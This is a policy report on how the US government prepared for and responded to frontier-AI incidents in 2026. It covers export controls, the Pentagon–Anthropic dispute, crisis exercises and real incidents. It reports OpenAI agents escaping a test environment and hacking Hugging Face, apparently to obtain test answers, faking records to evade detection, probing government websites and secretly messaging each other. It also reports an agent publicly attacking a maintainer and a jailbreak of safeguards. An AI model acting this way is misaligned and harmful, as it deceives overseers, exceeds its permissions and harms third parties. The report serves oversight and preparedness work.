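In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Transformer reports that Mythos went offline and that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The restrictions on Anthropic were temporary, but they are the best evidence that the government can, in practice, get a frontier model off the market without a new law.

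The restrictions are poor evidence of a plan. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to Trump, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, apparently mattered less. CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but its findings had little effect. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, citing the news agency UPI, connects the restrictions with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A developer trying to learn from the case would have struggled to tell which official to persuade or what finding would lead to another ban.

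Export law also covers only some of what officials might want to stop. It applies to sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners, so a developer that could reliably separate its American users from foreign ones might continue to serve the Americans. It also does not clearly let officials stop a company from using a model internally, and the attack on Hugging Face began during internal use.

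The president has other powers that Congress granted for different emergencies. The last column of this table applies each one to the case of a model that has copied itself to rented computers.

| Power | What officials can do with it | How far it would help with an escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence to send chips, software or models abroad | They could stop a developer from offering the model overseas, but copies already running abroad would be unaffected |
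| Defense Production Act | Put government orders ahead of other customers' and demand information from industry | It could produce facts about the model and perhaps priority use of computers to search for it; an order to switch machines off would be a new use |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | It might reach a foreign customer's cloud account, but hardly an accident between two American companies |
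| Section 3252, a military procurement law | Exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because an adversary might sabotage them | It could keep the model out of those systems |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Exclude a supplier whose product someone might sabotage or manipulate | It could remove the model from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defense work |

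None of these laws clearly lets an official order an American cloud company to shut down an American customer's machines. A president facing a disaster would probably give the order anyway, but the company's lawyers might spend the first hours looking for a law that would protect the company if it complied.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute tested the last two laws in the table in 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two that barred mass surveillance of Americans and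 lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and that no supplier would ever have a veto over his department. Both positions are serious, because Anthropic knew more about how its model failed, while the Pentagon, unlike Anthropic, is accountable to elected leaders.

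On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a risk under both procurement laws and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

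Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act can force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms. That question would matter in an emergency if a company objected to how officials planned to use its model.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under section 3252, along with the wider ban on contractors. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Government lawyers had also dropped the main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin ruled that section 3252 did not cover a company that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which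 violated the First Amendment. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result, two to one, on the designation under the 2018 act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the outcome depended largely on how the two laws are worded. Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without bad intentions. On this reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to meet the act's test. The judges wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply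 Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

The rulings are compatible on the two statutes but conflict on the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court saw a failed contract negotiation. The appeals judges also gave more weight to urgency, because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. They accepted that Hegseth could act first and hear the company's objections afterwards. That part of the decision would help an official who had to remove a dangerous model from military systems.

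The power the Pentagon won is still limited. It can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, but ETV Bharat notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The Pentagon also cannot use the 2018 act to stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public or to make the company change the model. Even within the Pentagon, the order allowed 180 days for removal. Although that is fast for replacing software, it would be extremely slow for containing a model that was behaving dangerously.

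The decision may affect other suppliers more broadly than the judges intended. National Law Review suggests the government could now treat any developer that can push out software updates as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the same question about a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could exclude any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. These are predictions by lawyers and a dissenting judge, and a later court could read the decision narrowly.

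If they are right, the decision makes safety planning harder. Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after the decision. A developer can now worry that a safeguard it adds for the accord will make its model refuse something the Pentagon wants, and that the Pentagon will call this manipulation. Officials could remove much of the worry by stating which safeguards they accept in military versions.

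On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, and that by August the government was discussing sensitive work with the company on Mythos. But the four-page memorandum came from Emil Michael, who is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and would be among the officials asking Anthropic for help if one of its models escaped.

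## Exercises and studies of gaps in preparedness

An exercise can reveal, before a crisis, that nobody has the power to give a necessary order. Most of the published evidence comes from researchers who worked through imagined AI crises on paper or asked officials and experts to act them out. This evidence is mainly relevant to the tests for owner, legal authority and rehearsal.

### Three crises on paper

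Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three crises:

- A developer uses a model to speed up its own AI research tenfold and loses control of it, as fewer and fewer of its researchers understand the experiments.
- A foreign government steals the weights of a powerful American model, probably with an insider's help.
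- A company publishes a model's weights, and within months somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards against making biological weapons.

The four authors wrote each scenario, listed the ways officials might learn of the danger and respond to it, and looked for gaps, all without players.

The paper found gaps at every stage. Biden's executive order was still in force and required developers to share the results of safety tests, but a company that noticed something alarming outside a formal test did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to alert, and a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. If the warning did get through, officials had few plans to follow, and the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. In the loss-of-control case, the paper called for officials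 to halt the model's development, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. There is still no law that clearly lets officials order that halt.

The study is more than two years old, and the government has since acted on some of its ten recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff a hotline with people trained to recognize an AI emergency | California's emergency office receives incident reports, and a New York office will do so from January | Partly, by states |
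| Place government auditors inside developers | Six companies have promised to hire external auditors, who will report to the companies' own boards | No |
| Create an office to prepare for AI emergencies | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies but has no known budget or power to give orders | Partly |
| Decide which agency does what | A developer can call Clayton, but several agencies still have overlapping jobs | Partly |
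| Write plans with clear triggers | Clayton has the job of developing plans, but the White House has not published any | Not visibly |
| Set up a quick way to warn other governments | Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel but have not said what would trigger a call | Partly |

Trump's repeal of Biden's order widened one gap by ending the federal duty to report safety tests. Awareness among officials has probably improved most. After the attacks of July 2026, few senior officials would need an explanation of why an uncontrolled model matters. That may not have been true as recently as November 2025, when CNAS was urging the government to make policymakers more aware of such scenarios and quicker to respond.

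Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council to get warnings to the right people in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. The council would combine scattered signals, ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and write a classified assessment after each meeting. She thinks this needs no new agency or statute. She is probably right about sharing information, since CISA already brought AI companies and officials together for that purpose under her leadership. But a council without new powers could not make a developer disclose something it wanted to hide.

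The 2024 study is limited by its choice of threats and by its reliance on disputed assumptions, including that AI could greatly speed up AI research. It calls its scenarios plausible but does not estimate how likely they are.

### The steps of a response

In October 2025 Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the government, published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*. According to Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, they argue that planning is urgent and concentrate on the institutions it would require. He finds that work in this young field generally follows much the same steps as NIST's advice on ordinary computer incidents:

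1. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Verification: somebody confirms that an AI system really is out of control.
3. Containment: officials or companies stop it from acting or spreading, by cutting off the computers, networks or power it needs.
4. Neutralization: they remove the threat before they lift those restrictions.
5. Recovery: they repair the damage done by the incident and by the response.

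Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralization because restoring service too early would let the emergency resume. A hostile model might leave dormant copies on many devices. In the case of the model on rented computers, a cloud company could close the suspicious account, see the activity stop and wrongly conclude that the emergency was over.

No federal agency is clearly responsible for containing or neutralizing an escaped AI system. CAISI or the NSA could help verify an escape, and FEMA has long experience with recovery, though not from this kind of disaster.

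Gruetzemacher also thinks that accidents and hostile systems need different preparations. If many AI agents interact too fast for people to supervise them, an automatic circuit breaker can stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. He argues that companies and regulators could install these breakers now with little political difficulty. Against a system that resists control, he proposes increasingly drastic measures that officials would authorize in advance, from closer monitoring to shutting down power and factories. Such a shutdown would do catastrophic harm, and he would accept it only to prevent an even worse outcome.

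His framework, which he calls preliminary, leaves out detection and verification, but he says the response should still work when those steps go badly. That is plausible for circuit breakers but hard to believe for the drastic measures, because a president who isn't sure that an AI caused a blackout will be reluctant to order another in response. When RAND put people in roughly this position, they first wanted to know who had attacked them.

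### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Some players were serving political appointees, civil servants or military officers. Others were former officials, including former deputy secretaries, and about two thirds were analysts.

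| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The first warning is a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. In Los Angeles, 26 people die. Reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

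The players could not settle on a response without knowing who or what was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI that nobody controlled, they needed Beijing's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. The players also did not know whether more attacks were coming, which made them favor more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

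They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups then wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but lacked the information and authority to do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Homeland Security Department's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad for deciding what to unplug. Private companies own most of the machines and some of the makers are abroad, so the government would need their cooperation at very short notice, which players doubted it could organize. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, but two groups also worried about how such switches would affect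 security and civil rights.

The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, but they did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. By the time the players learned this, it was very late to act on it. Every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

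Every group also wanted to work with China and thought a private channel to Beijing, set up before the crisis, would have helped. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phones and networks officials would use to organize a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but did not agree. Some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

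RAND's account pools notes from the four runs and lists capabilities and plans that players wished they'd had, such as a way to analyze unfamiliar AI models quickly, backups for essential services, and a detailed response plan. It does not give a single final recommendation to the president. Many players thought that an effective response to agents that had spread so far might be almost impossible. On that view, the decisions that mattered most came before the first turn. This fits the capability-planning pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, who judged that a government could not improvise most of what it would need in a loss of control.

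Pooling officials' and analysts' choices makes it hard to tell whether the two groups chose differently. This matters because nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts. But the problems with attribution and shutdowns came up in all four runs, including the fourth, where every player was a current or former official, so the analysts' inexperience does not fully explain them.

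The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel like the one the players wanted, but the shutdown problem remains.

### When to warn other governments

A channel is useful only if officials know when to use it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents. It classifies each one as "escalate" (governments should coordinate), "alert" (governments should share information or offer help) or "discard".

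Officials applying the criteria would first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude the subject, as they often do for military uses. They would then escalate three kinds of event immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model's weights; or a developer loses control of its model. This idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox. For other incidents, officials would look for a common cause with earlier ones, rate the harm, and consider whether it crosses borders and whether it can be undone. They would also consider near misses.

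Five of the ten incidents ended in "escalate", two in "alert" and three in "discard". In one of the escalated incidents, users of xAI's model Grok made sexualized images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-point scale of harm, too low to escalate, but together the images rated 4 or 5. However, the paper also found that the incident did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's own definitions, so another team might have decided differently.

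The paper criticizes California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act because both usually require a report only after harm occurs. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model but be unable to see what the thief does with it, while the people who notice the harm may not know about the theft. If the law requires both pieces of information, possibly nobody will know enough to report.

They also left the attacker's intent out of their criteria, because officials rarely know it early. Officials can send a warning before they choose a response, so this need not conflict with the RAND exercise, in which players could not choose a response until they knew who was behind the attack. If China were a suspect, American officials might still not want to tell Beijing that their power plants were failing. An agreed list of events that always require a call would make it easier to send the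 warning anyway.

This study offers little evidence about escaped models, because none of the ten incidents involved one. The closest was an AI coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The team's final rating for that incident was "alert". The same team wrote the criteria and judged the cases, so it wants several outside parties to test the criteria in exercises.

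Other researchers want officials to watch for earlier signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven, including deception and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while seeming to behave as intended. Watching for these signs could give officials more time than waiting for an escape, but would probably cause more false alarms.

### Other games

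RAND has used the same format for other crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which a virus designed by AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior government officials. An earlier report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers another scenario, Two Moonshots.

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore possible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Facilitators repeatedly saw AI races make the situation less stable, and saw that the interests of companies and countries were hard to reconcile. In the games, international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Patterns that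 recur across 43 games are interesting, but the evidence is what facilitators noticed, and their expectations may have influenced that.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, is also the basis for a crisis game run by its forecasters. *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, a player's account on the forum LessWrong, describes a session with about a dozen people. The roles included a president, a chief of staff, one person representing everyone working on AI safety, and a rogue AI, played by the writer. The forecasters had used about 25 such games to develop the forecast, according to a teaching guide also called *AI 2027*. Because the games and the forecast helped shape each other, the games can't count as independent support for the forecast.

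Governments have held exercises too. CISA's partnership with industry ran one on an AI security incident in June 2024. In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington in April 2025 and describes it in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

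### How far to trust the results

Scenario writers decide much of what players will find. In Robot Insurgency, RAND deliberately emphasized loss of control, and by the second turn the agents had spread across the world regardless of what the players had recommended. An exercise built this way can't show how likely such a crisis is or whether quick action would have stopped it. Its design also almost guarantees that early preparation will look essential. RAND's funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on the dangers of AI, though RAND says donors don't influence its findings.

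The players were not the officials who would make the decisions in a real crisis. Some had once held such jobs, but they had nothing at stake. RAND asked players to represent their office's interests without imitating the person who held it at the time. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but it makes the game a poor guide to what Trump would do, or to what a cabinet secretary would say with the president in the room and markets falling.

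The published exercises may also differ from the unpublished ones. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run "hundreds of immersive simulations", while its reports on Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover 14 runs between them. RAND's Rich Girven has promised more reports and eventually a comparison across scenarios. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether players in the other sessions did better. Governments have good reasons to keep their own exercises secret, so a short public list does not show that such exercises are rare.

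These weaknesses make the games less reliable as evidence about the future, but matter much less for what we can learn from them about the present. When participants, including former deputy secretaries, can't say how the government would shut down a set of privately owned machines, that is a real gap, however far-fetched the scenario. There may have been a plan that none of them knew about, but it would still have failed the owner test, which requires the other people involved to know who is in charge.

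The next step would be to rehearse with the people who would take part in a real response. RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again, giving players draft plans to criticize and some of the tools they asked for. Clayton's task force could start with the much simpler case of the model on rented computers, a drill it could run in an afternoon before it reports to Trump in February.

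## How government responded to the incidents of 2026

Between April and December 2026, federal officials had to deal with at least five real problems involving frontier models. All five were far milder than the crises in RAND's games, and they apparently injured nobody, but officials had to respond with the staff and laws they had. The record is most useful for showing how the government learned of each problem, who took charge and what legal power they used.

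| Case | Who noticed first | When the government knew | Who led, and with what power | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turns out to be very good at hacking (April) | Anthropic | By May | The White House, with an executive order that left review voluntary | One to two months from release to order |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Apparently the author of a report on Fable's safeguards | By June 12 | The Commerce Department, under export-control law | Hours to stop access, two weeks to restore some of it |
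| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face | By July 16 | The FBI received a complaint, but no agency visibly led | At most 7 days to reach law enforcement and 14 to reach the White House |
| OpenAI's agents probe federal websites (disclosed in September) | OpenAI and Transluce, a research lab | By September 25 | No agency visibly led | Unclear |
| AI companies find weaknesses in encryption (disclosed in December) | The companies | By December 2 | The NSA, which is responsible for securing military and intelligence networks | Unclear |

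### A warning in April, an order in June

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. Nothing had gone wrong yet, so officials had some time to prepare. Their main response was the order Trump signed on June 2, which let developers decide whether to submit a model for review. The review process launched on July 2, according to Semafor.

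According to *US Policy Pulse* (2026), a digest of news reports, the NSA was already using Mythos for hacking operations by early June, with help from Anthropic's engineers. Trump had banned the company's technology from federal agencies in February, but the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, still had time to remove it. If the reports are right, some officials knew a good deal about what the model could do from using it as customers.

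Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a government order. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had disabled the models for its American customers too. It probably did so because it could not tell American users from foreign ones in one evening.

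The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the concern in detail and that officials had described just one limited method, verbally. It said other companies' models could already do the same thing, and that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known more than it said. But Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. If so, officials examined the model, let it go on sale, and then withdrew it over a kind of weakness that Anthropic thinks every developer's models have.

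This was the quickest federal action of the year, but it fails the trigger test. By June 26 the government was allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos to some American companies, and Trump had asked OpenAI to delay releases for security reasons, according to news items collected in OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

The suspension had a drawback even if it was justified. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) in August, senators warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if American ones seemed liable to "sudden access disruptions based on a black-box U.S. Government process". A published threshold would reduce that worry and still let the government act.

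### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The hacking took place between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack and called in outside specialists. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

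OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were behind the breach of Hugging Face's systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two days later, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The government therefore learned of the attack, and later who was behind it, because companies chose to say so.

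The attack had been over for ten days by then and there was nothing left to switch off, so "monitoring" was a more reasonable response than it sounds. It was also unclear what the FBI should do. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, so a prosecution would have been difficult.

The better chances to act came earlier, inside OpenAI. Casar (2026), a letter to the company from Representative Greg Casar, gives a chronology based on reports by OpenAI and outside investigators. Agents first got past the barrier between OpenAI's systems and the internet on May 26. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued both times.

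Suppose the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule had already been law, and OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as a loss of control. Officials would have heard by June 30, nine days before the hacking began. They could not have warned Hugging Face, since nobody knew it would be the target, but they could have asked OpenAI to stop the tests until it understood the alert. (California's slower reporting rule might also have applied, because investigators later found that agents had faked records to avoid detection.)

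Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It tried to use frontier models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but safeguards kept the models from processing the attackers' commands, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI later gave the company access to models without those filters. The senators raised the same problem in their August letter. Officials could fix it at little expense before the next attack by agreeing with developers on which defenders can get such access and how quickly.

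In Congress, the attack prompted the AI Kill Switch Act and drew attention to Senator Mark Warner's earlier proposal that developers submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. Warner said the attack was "precisely why we need secure testing", according to The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident*. But a check just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack, which began during OpenAI's own testing. Warner also wanted agencies to have "visibility throughout the process", which might have helped if it meant access to test results in May and June.

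### Websites in Washington and Canberra

On August 10, former officials and security experts warned that an AI agent could accidentally get into federal networks through old computer systems, contractors or agencies' own use of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several federal websites in unexpected ways.

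Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that the agents had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or seen anything confidential. Transluce, which had been investigating independently, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It found further activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at five state governments, though it could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI.

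Most of the activity was probably harmless. Reading a public web page is not a break-in, and OpenAI described most of what it had reviewed as routine research. The attempt on the Education Department was crude, and a spokesperson said the department's checks found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases".

These incidents involved the government's own websites, the one place where officials could look without a company's permission, but the published accounts credit OpenAI and Transluce with the discoveries. The Education Department may have blocked the attempt at the time without recognizing it as unusual, since government websites constantly face crude attacks. To see a pattern, somebody would have had to compare records from several agencies and know which traffic came from AI agents. CISA would be a natural choice for this work, but in the published accounts the Education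 Department spoke only for itself and nobody spoke for the government as a whole.

Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI had by then notified "dozens" of organizations and expected its review to take months. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that it had not worked as fast as he would have liked. Some delay is understandable because the logs are enormous, but during those months the company alone decides whom to tell first.

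On June 18, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program. OpenAI knew about it in August. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* gives September 10 as the date OpenAI told the Australian government, 84 days after the access.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then told the public about the breach himself. He gave the date and said that no one's personal information appeared to have been compromised. In the American case, most of the details came from OpenAI, Transluce and unnamed sources. The Australian government was no better at detecting the agents, but its citizens heard what happened from an official accountable to them.

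### Weaknesses in encryption

The government did best with a problem that had not yet led to an attack. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that one of its unreleased models had made progress on mathematical problems that protect newer forms of encryption. On Wednesday, the NSA separately warned of previously unknown weaknesses in encryption that people already use, which AI companies had privately reported to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. An official would not name the companies.

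The NSA called this "a significant threat" when combined with the danger from quantum computers, which may eventually break much of today's encryption. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger methods. The same day, in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Super Intelligence Force and the accord's signatories repeated that assessment the next day, CNA reports.

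ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* took these statements to mean that the agencies disagreed. But it also quotes Steve Povolny, a security researcher who thinks they were answering different questions. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until better computers or mathematics can unlock them. By then, a card payment made this week will be worthless to them, but a list of agents abroad might still be useful. So encryption can be safe enough for most purposes today while some secrets already need stronger protection. Povolny's explanation is convincing, but a manager who read only one of the statements could easily have missed the distinction.

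The NSA's advisory also listed steps for upgrading, and the agency recommended that operators isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others publicly supported the upgrade.

This was easier to handle than the Hugging Face case and required no new plan for AI. The companies knew whom to tell, because security researchers have long reported flaws privately before publishing them. The NSA understood the subject and already had the job of protecting the most sensitive networks. The government also had a remedy in stronger encryption, which it had been urging people to adopt for years.

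Outsiders can't fully check how well the government responded, because it has not said when it first learned of the weaknesses or how serious they are. It has good reasons to keep quiet until people have upgraded. Anthropic's separate finding is also awkward because it concerns the newer methods people are supposed to adopt. CBS News cites a group of cryptographers who say that danger remains largely hypothetical for now.

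### Who investigated

Companies and outside researchers have published nearly all the detailed evidence about these incidents. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published technical accounts of the July attack. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, produced an independent review. Transluce reported on the government websites.

No federal body appears to have published its own investigation. The Department of Homeland Security used to have a suitable body for this, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought officials and private experts together to study major attacks. In 2024 the board published a detailed report on how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email, and blamed Microsoft's poor security culture. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Agencies may have studied the 2026 incidents in secret, but other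 developers can't learn much from unpublished findings.

The METR and Redwood review shows why it matters who investigates. It found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated, about 700 had joined the attack, and none had alerted a human. The review reported these findings even though they were embarrassing for OpenAI, but OpenAI set its terms. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered roughly the week of the break-in. Casar gives a longer period, June 26 to July 13, and adds that the investigators had six days of supervised access. On either account, they could not examine what the agents had done in May.

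That left out an important episode. On September 4 a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had been posting messages to one another on an old German website for software developers. It had found about 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posting stopped abruptly after visits from people linked to OpenAI, so the researchers concluded that the company had probably noticed and shut the agents down. The next day OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, which it published later that month. Those rules, which OpenAI wrote for itself, may now be the most complete American rules on disclosing this kind of incident.

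Officials asked many questions, but most of them had no way to insist on an answer.

| Date | Who | What they wanted | Could they compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Fifteen Republican state attorneys general | OpenAI to keep its records and stop certain hacking tests | Yes, under state law |
| August 10 and September 2 | Representative Casar | Logs, and a count of earlier escapes | No |
| September 9 | Senator Richard Blumenthal | A list of incidents and of limits on the outside review | No |
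| September 10 | Senator Josh Hawley | Answers from OpenAI about the attack | Only through a committee |
| September 30 (when an official confirmed it) | Federal Trade Commission | Information from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Yes |
| October | Representative Lofgren and other senior House Democrats | Five companies' security practices and unexpected incidents | No |

Casar waited three weeks for OpenAI's reply and called it insufficient. OpenAI had referred him to reports that were already public or soon would be, and had not released the logs. He also noted that the reply did not name any law enforcement body or agency that OpenAI had informed. OpenAI may still have informed one, since companies often keep such contacts confidential and someone had briefed Kratsios.

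Blumenthal (2026) asked sharper questions than most: whether OpenAI had denied the outside investigators anything they requested, when it had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the break-ins, and whether it had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. OpenAI already had this committee, which was similar to the fourth layer of the White House accord, before anyone signed the accord, so the answers would help show how useful such a committee is.

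Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). As a Republican in the Senate majority, he had a better chance than Blumenthal of getting a committee to issue a subpoena. The two senators already sponsor the same testing bill, and a joint inquiry would have been hard for OpenAI to ignore.

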